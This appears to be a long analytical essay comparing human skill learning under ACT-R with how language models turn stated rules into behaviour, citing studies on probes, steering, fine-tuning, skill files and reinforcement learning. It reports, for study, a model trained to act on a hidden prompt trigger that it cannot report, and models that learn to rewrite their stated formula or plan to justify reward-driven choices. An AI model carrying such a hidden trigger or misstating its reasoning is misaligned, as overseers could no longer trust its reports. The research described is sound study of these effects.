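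Qwen 2.5 7B received 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients, and doctors had judged 144 of these to involve a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. But the model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%.

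The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour. But the two figures measure different things, so the difference has no clear meaning. A probe that ranks cases well can still miss many hazards if its threshold for flagging them is high. The program that scored the model's answers was also too strict. It looked for keywords and often missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program put the model's detection rate at 72.9%.

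The probe's score may also be too high. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only recognised which cases were real, and labelled every invented case a hazard and every real one harmless, would get an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did better than that, so it probably picked up something about danger, but 98.2% likely overstates how much.

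Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal activity:

- Their most successful method calculated the average difference between the activity in detected and missed cases, then added a large multiple of it while the model was answering. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections.
- Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards. Boosting the top 20 changed none of the model's decisions. The researchers had trained the tool that finds these features on only 400 cases, so the fault may lie with the tool.
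- In a different model, Steerling-8B, which has built-in medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts had much the same effect.

At best, the interventions fixed about a quarter of the errors. Self-patching had looked more promising, but it moved activations the network had already computed, and the best patch was chosen after the answers were known. In the clinical study, one correction had to work for many different cases, which is a harder test.

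A more basic reason for caution is that a probe, which learns from labelled examples, may find a pattern that plays no part in how the model decides. A historian can often date a letter from its spelling, but the writer did not use the spelling to work out the year. Similarly, activity that differs between emergencies and routine cases need not be the model's judgement that something is an emergency. Successful steering would have been evidence that the model used the pattern. Without that evidence, we can say only that the information is present. This is a much weaker claim than that the model knows it, and weaker still than that the model has something like a person's ability to state a rule.

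### A constant push instead of a rule

So far, the question has been why stored knowledge fails to affect behaviour. But fine-tuning sometimes affects a model's behaviour far beyond the examples it trained on. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) investigates what changes inside the model in such cases.

The experiments used Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier research. In the first, the model learned to choose either the risky or the safe option in various situations, and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risky or cautious. In the second, it learned the distances and directions from various cities to "City 12345" and then had to say which real city this was. The third task replaced the city with an unnamed mathematical function. In the fourth, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared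 in the prompt.

For most of the experiments, the researchers restricted fine-tuning to one layer, which made its effect easier to see. They recorded what the fine-tuned part added to the network's activity at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks they checked, the additions almost all lay along the same line in both texts. To a good approximation, the model had learned to add one fixed list of numbers, or vector.

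The researchers also trained such a vector directly, without changing the weights. On every task except the trigger task, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning. In the risk task, some of the fine-tuned vectors were readable. For example, the tokens closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents caution internally and uses that representation for many purposes, so pushing the model in that direction changes both its choices and how it describes itself.

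This is quite unlike a production rule, which has a condition. If h stands for the activity at some point in the network and v for the vector, the contrast is:

- Constant push: h becomes h + v, always.
- If-then rule: h becomes h + v if the condition holds, and otherwise stays the same.

A model that has learned to take risks in this way is more like a person in a reckless mood than a person who has learned when a risk is worth taking.

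The trigger task shows why the distinction is hard to draw from behaviour alone. The researchers added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still took risks when the trigger was present and played safe when it was not, almost without error on new examples of the same kind. The rest of the network therefore supplied the condition. The vector seems to have changed which earlier tokens the network attended to, so it had a different effect when the trigger was among them. But the model failed the out-of-context part of the test, which was to report that it had a trigger.

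These findings apply only to some kinds of training. All four tasks used examples of the behaviour rather than a stated rule, so the findings do not explain what happens when a model reads about Pangolin. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added their directly trained vector only at the code name, in effect supplying the condition by hand. When they fine-tuned all the layers on those two tasks, as developers more commonly do, the model hardly generalised.

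Still, a constant push could make it look as if demonstrations had taught a model a rule. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on German answers under the name Pangolin, and it then answers in German whenever they call it Pangolin. It may have learned that Pangolin answers in German, or it may just have become more inclined to write German under any name. To find out, the developers would have to call it something else and ask it a question in English.

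## What practice does

For a person, practising a rule means using it. The geometry student improved by applying the side-angle-side postulate to new problems, and according to the second prediction, rereading the postulate would not have had the same effect.

A language model learns nothing lasting from applying a rule in a conversation, and when developers train it on documents that state the rule, it only practises reciting the rule. If the second prediction holds for models, more of this training should make a model better at stating the rule without changing what it does.

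### Three hundred copies of a rule

Pangolin was one of seven fictional chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented for their 2023 experiments. Each had a single task:

- Pangolin answers in German.
- Albatross answers incorrectly.
- Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective.
- Aardvark gives a country's international calling code.
- Kakapo picks out the name in a piece of text.
- Narwhal says whether a text is positive or negative.
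- Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each one-sentence description. The longest runs went through the data five times, so the model processed each sentence 1,500 times. The researchers then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, naming the chatbot but not its task. The model performed the task correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring. One pass through the data gave better results than five. Repeating the rule did not teach the behaviour, so the second prediction holds so far.

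It held less well when the researchers replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. They had checked that no paraphrase contained an example of the task, so the model had still never practised it. Rereading a rule in varied wording therefore helps a model in a way that rereading the same sentence does not.

The experiment does not show why variety helps. Word order may be part of the reason, since that paraphrase puts German before Pangolin, and models often learn a fact only in the direction they read it. Variety may also help because a network can memorise one sentence as a string of words, but can predict 300 rewordings more easily if it represents what they have in common.

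An average of 17% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that played Quokka perfectly and failed at everything else would score 14%. Quokka's task is only to repeat a sentence quoted in its description.

Berglund and colleagues report scores for individual chatbots only for a version in which the model also trained on descriptions of three other chatbots, with 50 demonstrations of each. One of the three was Oryx, which replies in French. This extra help raised the average for the original seven to 37%. The model was right every time as Quokka, about 70% of the time as Raccoon, 60% as Aardvark, 10% as Kakapo and Narwhal, and never as Pangolin or Albatross. Without Quokka, the average is about 25%. When the model had the demonstrations but the descriptions were not paraphrased, it did no better than an untrained model.

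Larger models did better. With paraphrases and demonstrations, the four sizes of GPT-3 averaged 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Even the smallest could recall the descriptions, so the difference was in acting on them. Part of that difference was general ability at the tasks, because smaller models also did worse when the description was in their context.

The behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the test. Across seven prompts, the largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42%. The researchers added a worked example for a different chatbot as a hint, but it made the model perform worse.

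Newer models still have a gap between recalling facts and using them, at least when they answer in a single pass. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B both learned new facts but mostly could not combine them. Even when models can use the facts they recall, use can lag behind recall. These experiments tested facts rather than instructions, so they do not exactly repeat the chatbot test. But Lampinen's group improved fine-tuning by giving a model more varied text about the same facts.

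Two researchers, one of whom had worked on the chatbot test, examined what happens when descriptions contradict demonstrations. They trained a model on chats in which an assistant always refused to give medical advice, and on statements that the assistant should give it in some circumstances. The statements made the model slightly more likely to give advice, and keyword matching could not explain the effect. In a similar test about people's demographic features, the effect grew only slightly between models with 330 million and 175 billion weights.

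### Two kinds of learning curve

The second prediction also says that gains shrink as practice goes on. Newell and Rosenbloom, who proposed chunking, argued in 1981 that many skills follow the same curve, which psychologists call the power law of practice:

T(n) = A + B·n⁻ᶜ

Here T(n) is the time a person takes on attempt n, A is the fastest time the person could reach, B is how much slower than A the first attempt was, and c sets the rate of learning. If c is 0.5, the excess over A halves by the fourth attempt, but does not halve again until the sixteenth, and then the sixty-fourth.

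The main rival is an exponential curve:

T(n) = A + B·e⁻ʳⁿ

On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining excess, so every halving takes the same number of attempts. Exponential curves and power laws are hard to tell apart in averaged data. Suppose two people both start 10 seconds above their fastest times, and one halves that excess with every attempt while the other takes ten attempts. Their average excess halves in under three attempts, then takes more than seven to halve again. The second halving takes longer, as it would under a power law, even though each person's excess halves at a constant rate. When Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to individual learners in 2000, exponentials usually fit better than power laws.

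ACT-R does not settle the dispute. In its utility formula, each repetition closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so utility changes exponentially. But utility determines which production rule a person uses, not how quickly they complete the whole task.

A model's training curve can look much like a person's learning curve. It usually measures loss, which for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly, and in pretraining it roughly follows a power law in the amount of text.

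The resemblance is misleading because loss does not measure speed. A single forward pass takes as long at the end of training as at the beginning. Loss on the statement of a rule also does not measure how well the model follows the rule. Suppose the probability of "German" after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in" rises from 1% to 50% and then to 99%. The loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.7 and then to 0.01. The model has become much better at completing the sentence, but it may still reply to every question in English. In the chatbot experiment, the four extra passes through the data presumably lowered the loss, but accuracy on the tasks fell.

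A better counterpart to a person's response time is the amount of text a model writes before it reaches an answer. *Procedural Generalization* (2026) similarly defines gaining procedural knowledge as doing less computation than before while still being correct.

### Training the written steps away

A model that reasons in writing is doing something like the interpretive step. Developers have two main ways to train it to stop, which correspond roughly to the two parts of knowledge compilation.

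*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) describes context distillation, in which a model answers questions with extra material in its context, such as an instruction, and is then trained to give the same answers without it. This resembles proceduralization, since the model no longer needs the instruction in its context. Developers can instead remove the written reasoning between question and answer. That is closer to composition, in which several steps become one. Trained this way, Llama 2 70B learned to ignore biased opinions in a prompt and to compare two chatbots' replies, but not to do complex maths.

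Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, removed the steps gradually. One of their tasks amounts to counting days of the week: start on a Tuesday, move forward three days, then five, then two, and so on for 25 moves, and name the final day. They trained small transformers in three ways:

1. Networks that saw only the moves and the final answer did not learn the task.
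2. Networks that trained on every intermediate day learned it easily, but had to write out all the days before answering.
3. Other networks began with every intermediate day, and the researchers then deleted the days from the training examples one at a time until only the answer was left.

The third method often worked. The networks, some with only one layer, immediately gave correct answers on new sequences, and there were far too many sequences to memorise.

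This goes beyond what ACT-R allows for people, who cannot compile a single rule for adding any three numbers. The networks learned something close to a rule for adding 25, though only around a seven-day cycle. In this respect, the fourth prediction fails for models, because their skill was less specific than a person's would be.

But it was also more fragile. When the researchers skewed the totals of the sequences, accuracy fell, and fell further the more steps they had deleted. Networks that still wrote out all the days were hardly affected. Tsilivis and colleagues compare this to people who do a task automatically and make more mistakes when conditions change.

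The comparison with the air traffic player fits the networks' outcome better than its cause. The player's compiled rule fails when the location built into it changes, whereas the days of the week had not changed in the networks' task. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the networks had trouble learning to combine many numbers at once from typical sequences alone. When the networks wrote out each day, they had to combine only two at once.

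The networks may have replaced the original procedure instead of speeding it up. Adding width, which lets a network do more in parallel, helped more than adding layers, so the networks were probably not computing the intermediate days one after another. Cycles of 11 or 13 were also harder to internalise than cycles of 14, 15 or 16. A person counting step by step would have no reason to find 13 harder than 14, but a network could handle a cycle of 14 as separate cycles of 2 and 7, whereas 13 is prime and cannot be split this way. The researchers offer this explanation only as a conjecture. If it is right, the networks learned a different procedure, while ACT-R's composition keeps the original steps and merges them.

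### What larger models gain and lose

Kalwar and colleagues tried to remove the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without a long stretch of written reasoning first. Their method works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem with full reasoning, and the researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is correct.
2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem and some or all of that reasoning.
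3. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and writes its own answer.
4. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If x is the problem, z is the reasoning that only the teacher sees and y is the student's answer, the quantity to minimise is

Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ teacher(· | x, z, y₍<ₜ₎) )

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student learns to write as though it had already done the reasoning in z.

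With all the reasoning hidden, the student got about 92% of school maths problems right, against 94% for the model with full reasoning, and wrote about an eighth as much. It still wrote nearly 300 tokens per answer. The original model wrote roughly the same amount with its reasoning switched off, and scored 86%. Plenty of working can fit in 300 tokens, so the student had probably not moved the whole calculation into its weights.

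Graph colouring is a harder test. The model must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, and a bare answer takes only about 70 tokens. The table compares the self-distilled students with models that received ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, using either the answers alone or the answers and the last part of the reasoning. All the trained models were trained only on graphs that need three or four colours.

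| Qwen3-4B | Graphs needing 3–4 colours | Graphs needing 6 colours | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with full reasoning | 92% | 45% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 88.7% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the last 30% of the reasoning and the answers | 94.2% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
| Self-distilled, all reasoning hidden | 11.5% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Self-distilled, first 70% of reasoning hidden | 97.5% | 79.5% | 87.7% |

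Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model cannot fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring, but their results for ordinary fine-tuning complicate this. The model trained on answers alone came within a few points of full reasoning on familiar graphs while writing almost 90 times less. However, it lost ability on other problems. It failed on most of the harder graphs, and when given a maths problem, it produced text until it reached its limit.

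People's skills are also specific, but not in this way. Anderson's typists kept their speed in a new text editor when the steps were the same, and colouring a graph with six colours takes much the same steps as colouring one with four. Someone who had practised four-colour puzzles until they were automatic would be slower with six, but could go back to checking each point against its neighbours, and could certainly still do arithmetic. In ACT-R, a compiled rule competes with the older, general rules without erasing them, whereas fine-tuning changes the same weights that the older abilities depend on.

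The damage is not inevitable. The model that kept the last 30% of its reasoning did better than the original model on both kinds of graph and lost only a few points on maths. It had also trained on its own attempts, which is closer to how a person practises than copying finished answers is.

A network can also keep the slow method alongside the fast one. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of examples with many, few or no written steps. Many of the networks could then either answer directly or write out every step, but the researchers had to tell them which to do. A skilled person usually notices that a problem is unfamiliar and slows down without being told.

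### The cost of each hidden step

Removing written steps is one way to get an immediate answer. Another is to train a model from the start on questions and answers without reasoning. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small networks on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that joined two, three or four facts, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The test questions used combinations the networks had not seen.

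In the larger dataset, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 two-step questions were enough for the networks to reach almost perfect accuracy. Three-step questions required 200,000 examples, and four-step questions required two million. With one million four-step questions, the networks scored 6.3%.

Each additional step multiplied the number of training examples the networks needed, mostly because it multiplied the number of possible combinations. Twenty relations make 400 two-step chains, 8,000 three-step chains and 160,000 four-step chains. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four steps. The networks did more than memorise, since the training questions covered half of all possible two-step questions and only an eighth of the four-step ones.

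Training on easier questions first reduced the number of questions needed to learn four-step problems from two million to 100,000, not counting the easier ones. Mixing in the same easier questions from the beginning helped much less. The complicated skill was easier to learn once its parts were in place, which is consistent with Anderson's account of learning.

Inside the trained networks, the early layers identified the first person in the chain and later layers the next ones, in order. This is the step-by-step arrangement that the networks counting days seem to have avoided. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of steps:

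L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of steps, p the network's numerical precision in bits, d its width and H the number of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. A wider network can therefore do the same task with fewer layers, but any given network is too small once there are enough steps.

A person who knows all four facts can answer a four-step question on the first attempt by working through it, and practice only makes them faster. These networks couldn't answer such questions at all without practice. This is their largest difference from people, and it arises because they had to answer in a single pass.

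### Skill files

Developers of AI agents often write the procedure down instead. A skill file is a document, sometimes with scripts and templates attached, that explains how to do a type of task. The agent's software places the file in the model's context when the model outputs a request for it. In *SoK*, a survey of such files, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call them "procedural memory" and cite ACT-R as the precedent.

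In ACT-R, a written instruction is declarative knowledge until practice compiles it into production rules. A language model has to interpret a skill file every time it reads it, so the file is closer to a novice's instruction sheet than to a production rule. An attached script is a better match for a production rule because it runs the same way every time without interpretation, although the model still has to decide to run it.

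Language models do better on practical tasks when they are given good written instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 such tasks, with and without skill files written by people who knew the field. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, probably because models already know more of the standard methods there. The study did not compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, and many files included working code, so not all of the gain came from following written rules.

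Compact files raised pass rates by 19.0 points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. Four or more files for one task also helped less than two or three, which resembles how people neglected rules after receiving extra instructions. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files made performance worse, sometimes because they led the model to use a more cumbersome method than the simple one it would otherwise have used.

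In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, having models write their own files first lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points compared with having no files. Some of the files contained confidently stated mistakes, some went unread, and writing them took effort away from the task.

A file can help only if the model opens it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the right files progressively harder to find. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

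| Skill files available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an order to read them | 55.4% |
| The right files, to read or not | 51.2% |
| The right files mixed with others | 43.5% |
| A search through 34,000 files, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the right ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when only the right files were available, the model read all of them in 49% of its attempts. Putting a rule in the context was supposed to avoid the problem of noticing that the rule applies, but the problem remained. Reading the files was not enough either. Kimi K2.5 opened at least one file in 86% of its attempts, and ordering it to read them all made no difference to its score. In later tests by Li and colleagues, which included newer models, finding the files was usually not the main obstacle, and many failures came after the model had opened them.

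Skill files can become specialised, much as skills do. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 skill files on 382 office and technical tasks. Even counting whichever of two versions did better, the files raised the share of fully correct results by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The gain may have been so much smaller than in SkillsBench because models had one attempt and no tools.

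The researchers then had the files revised based on earlier attempts. A file about handling PDFs improved results on project managers' tasks by 11.7 points after it was revised for those tasks. A version revised for data scientists' tasks improved results on those by 6.2 points. When the researchers swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The models using the files had not practised anything, although this pattern looks like the fourth prediction. The specialisation was in the text, where an editor could find and remove it, which nobody can do with a production rule.

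## What feedback teaches

People who practice a skill usually see the results. A geometry student finds out whether the proof works, and someone playing an air traffic game sees the plane land or run out of fuel. According to the fifth prediction, these outcomes determine which of several competing production rules is used. If language models learn the same way, they should come to act on a rule when doing so brings good results.

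### What each kind of training corrects

An actor playing Pangolin might know the rule that the character replies in German, but absent-mindedly reply in English. The director's complaint is about the reply, so it can change how the actor uses the rule.

Training a model on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" corrects only its predictions of the words, and those corrections shrink as the model memorises the sentence. During this training, the model never replies as Pangolin, so it is never corrected for replying in the wrong language.

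In reinforcement learning, the score applies to the reply itself. If German replies score 1 and English replies score 0, training makes German replies more probable.

A model can earn a reward only for something it sometimes does. If German replies are rewarded but the model gives one only once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 37% chance of going 10,000 attempts without a reward. The actor can avoid this wait by recalling the rule and trying German.

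### Outcomes in the context

A model can also learn about outcomes without training if its context lists them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* used a gambling problem of this kind. The model faced 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own fixed average. It had 50 presses, and its context listed the earlier presses and their rewards. The experiments mainly used Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

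To test whether models followed outcomes or repetition, researchers wrote histories that repeated the same button press up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, even when another had given a higher reward, a tendency the researchers call frequency bias. The largest model chose the repeated button 14% of the time and was much more likely to choose the one that had given the highest reward.

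The fifth prediction therefore fails for the smallest model, at least within a context. The largest model followed rewards but stopped exploring too early. With ten buttons, it tried 6.5 on average, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. An ACT-R model would occasionally have tried the other buttons because of random noise.

### How the study scored knowing and doing

To measure the knowing-doing gap, Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B play 64 games by calculating and following UCB scores, which give little-tried buttons a bonus. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest really had the highest score, even if the arithmetic was inexact.

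They called a press optimal if it chose the button with the highest score, and greedy if it chose the best button among those already tried when an untried one scored higher. The results, as shares of all presses, were:

| Written reasoning | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives the share of correct reasoning as 87% in its main text and 89% in an appendix, though these figures add up to 90%. When its reasoning was correct, the model pressed greedily about 64% of the time and optimally about 24%.

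Much of the 64% could come from one persistent tendency to avoid new buttons, so these numbers may make the failure look more varied than it was. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so the optimal choice is always an untried button until none are left. If a model never presses one of the buttons, every press after it has tried the others counts as a failure, however sensible those presses are.

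A sample reply in the paper also raises doubts about whether the model "knew" what to do. Gemma2 27B scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and the untried buttons at infinity, adding that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The right choice by its own scores was an untried button, so the gap in this example was between two things the model wrote before it acted.

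Telling the model in strong terms that infinite scores always win made little difference. Making it press every button once at the start helped much more. In the earlier version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, this brought Gemma2 27B almost level with UCB without any training. This suggests that the model's main problem was one kind of choice rather than a general inability to use what it had calculated. It doesn't prove that the model had started to follow UCB, since choosing the best payer so far often works well once every button has been tried.

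### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning. A model reasoned, pressed a button and received the payout as a reward, with a penalty of 5 if it failed to name a valid button. After 30,000 updates, they tested the models on new games.

After training, the 2B and 9B models both lost less money relative to always pressing the best button, although the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one in at least one comparison. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points after first falling. An extra reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share from 50% to 70%.

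Training also weakened frequency bias. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the 2B model's share of repeated choices fell from 70% to 35%. The bias remained strong when there were many more repetitions, but the model's choices now depended more on rewards and less on repetition, as the fifth prediction requires.

The 2B model also improved at tic-tac-toe, where a win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random. Against a strong search program it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from nearly always losing to drawing on average. Without a list of legal moves, it averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

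Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. They showed that the trained models played better, but they did not measure the gap after training. They had measured it only in the 27B model, because the smaller models had trouble calculating the scores, and they trained only the smaller models. In tic-tac-toe, they did not score knowing separately.

The distinction matters because a model can learn to behave as a rule requires without ever writing the rule down. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on the choices that UCB makes, in one case with the calculations written out and in the other with the choices alone. Both versions played about as well as UCB.

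### One reward for everything written

Deciding what to change after an attempt goes badly is called credit assignment. In ACT-R, a reward changes only the utilities of the production rules that fired. A good rule for comparing scores can therefore lose utility because a bad rule then pressed the wrong button. But the UCB formula is stored separately as a fact, so the reward does not change it.

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, which adjust the probability of everything the model wrote. In the simplest version, the change to the weights is proportional to

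A · Σₜ ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward. The same A multiplies every token, whether it belongs to the stated rule, the calculation or the final choice.

Suppose a model faces the same decision ten times. The red button gives a reward of 0.4, and the blue button is untried. The correct rule is to try blue, while a greedy rule is to press the best button so far. The model writes the correct rule six times but follows it only twice. The table shows the advantage of each attempt if blue's reward is high or low.

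| Rule written | Button pressed | Attempts | Advantage if blue pays 1 | Advantage if blue pays 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Blue | 2 | +0.48 | −0.24 |
| Correct | Red | 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Greedy | Red | 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

If blue gives a reward of 1, the advantages for the correct rule add up to +0.48, so the model becomes more likely to write it. If blue gives 0.1, they add up to −0.24, and the model becomes more likely to write the greedy rule. Training also reinforces the four attempts in which the model stated the correct rule but broke it. Counting later rewards, as Schmied and colleagues did, reduces this problem because finding a good button brings higher rewards over the rest of the game.

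Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, observed a stated rule changing in this way. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B a reward of 1 whenever it pressed the button that UCB would have chosen, and did not grade its reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made mistakes in the arithmetic. By the end, 98% of its explanations contained a different formula:

- UCB: average payout + C·√(log t / n)
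- The model's version: average payout + C·√(log(n + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of times the model has pressed that button, t is the total number of presses and C is a constant. Under UCB, a button's bonus grows while it goes unpressed. If C is 0.5 and n is 2, the bonus rises from 0.54 after ten total presses to 0.84 after 300. In the model's version it stays at 0.37, so the model may never again press a button that gave low rewards early on.

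The trained model pressed the best button 85.7% of the time over 300 presses, compared with 63.1% before training and 80.6% for UCB itself. But in five of 64 games (7.8%), it never pressed the best button again after the fiftieth press, which never happened with the untrained model. Five games is a small number, but the result fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that UCB itself mostly chooses the best-paying button late in a game, so a reward for copying UCB largely rewards greedy choices.

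The model's choices matched its new formula better than they matched UCB. Reward had thus brought the model's stated formula and its choices closer together, partly by changing the formula. The model still did not follow the new formula strictly, and over 86% of its departures from it were greedy presses. A gambler modeled in ACT-R might also learn to ignore UCB if it seemed to pay badly, but would still remember the original formula.

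These results also complicate the claim that reinforcement learning makes models less greedy. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, training made a small model explore more, but all the trained models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail were more likely than the original model to choose the option that had given the best rewards up to that point. The studies used different models, prompts and rewards, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

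### The gap before and after training

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the knowing-doing gap before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about scientific papers by writing a plan and then carrying it out. The model imitated worked examples, then practised on 400 questions with separate rewards for the plan and the rest of the answer. Afterwards, the researchers gave the original and trained models 64 gambling problems, each with three buttons and 50 decisions, and included the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula in the prompt.

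When its reasoning was correct, the trained model acted on it 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model. The training included no gambling, so practice at the test cannot explain the difference. The model may have become more inclined to follow its own plans in general.

The evidence is weak, however. The trained model reasoned correctly on only 16.5% of decisions and the original on 13.7%, so the comparison is between roughly 266 correct actions out of 528 and 182 out of 438. These were different sets of decisions, and one may have been easier. Pressing one of three buttons at random would match correct reasoning about a third of the time. Random scores would also rank the right button first about a third of the time, so the lower rates of correct reasoning suggest that many replies had missing or unreadable scores.

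On the gambling test, Wang and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original. They had also trained versions without plans, or with a single ordinary reward, but did not report their results on this test, so it is impossible to tell whether practice at following plans mattered or whether any similar training would have helped.

Newer models can have a smaller gap between knowing and acting without training on the test. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two variants of qwen3-235b on tasks that require an outside tool. For each variant, it takes the share of cases in which the model correctly judged that it needed a tool but acted wrongly, then subtracts the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary variant and 1.96 for the one that reasons at length. A difference near zero could also mean that both kinds of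 mismatch are equally common. The comparison also does not separate the effects of training from those of extra written reasoning.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two possible actions, but reopened in games with three.

### Practice at the rule or practice at the task

A trained model that makes better choices may have learned to act on the rule it states, as the human account requires, or it may have learned which choices are rewarded, regardless of what it writes. To tell these apart, researchers could train one group of models on actions alone and another on acting in line with a correct plan. They could also give each model the same correct reasoning and record only what it does next, so that differences in planning cannot affect the result.

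*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to both tests, using models that operate phone apps. At each step the model takes the screen as input, writes a plan and outputs an action, such as a tap. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 10,000 examples. The reward for correct actions was the same for all four, but the training handled mistakes differently in each.

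| Training | Phone tasks completed, out of 116 | Actions that matched the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the action | 70 | 83.7% |
| Also corrects wrong actions, whatever the plan | 71 | 80.0% |
| Corrects wrong actions only when the plan was right | 73 | 86.4% |
| Also protects the right plan from the penalty | 80 | 89.7% |

The most informative version is the one that corrected actions regardless of the plan. It completed one more task than the first version, and its accuracy at locating items on a phone screen rose from 91.8% to 96.0%. But its actions matched its plans less often, and in a second setting of the same test the match rate fell from 86.4% to 78.5%. Training can therefore make a model better at parts of a task while making its actions less consistent with its plans.

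Correcting the model's actions only when its plan was right strengthened the link between plan and action. This training keeps the written plan and makes the correct action more probable after it and the wrong action less probable. A wrong action therefore no longer makes the model less likely to write the right plan. A human coach can give the same correction in a few words ("right idea, wrong button").

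The researchers also had models continue from the same written reasoning. In one example, the plan was to tap a plus sign. The model trained with only the ordinary reward launched the app instead, while the model with the full training tapped it as planned. Cai and colleagues report that their correction improved the execution of valid plans more generally, which is better evidence for a link between saying and doing than a higher task score.

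This still only partly supports the human account. "Tap the plus sign" is an intention for one screen, but the rule in the novice explanation is general, and the learner has to work out what it requires. Also, a person who says "I'll press green" and then presses blue is more likely to have slipped than to need practice.

Rewarding agreement directly does not solve the problem. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses such a reward, based on keywords in the model's reasoning. Cai and colleagues object that a model can also increase agreement by changing its plan to justify a wrong action, as the gambling model changed its formula.

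Models do not always need rewards for outcomes to learn to use what they know. Ahn and colleagues trained a model to decide whether to object or answer before responding to a question, which substantially reduced the number of flawed questions it answered. The training drew on the model's existing ability to spot flaws when asked directly, and taught it when to use that ability. This is hard to describe as turning a stated rule into a skill through trial and error.

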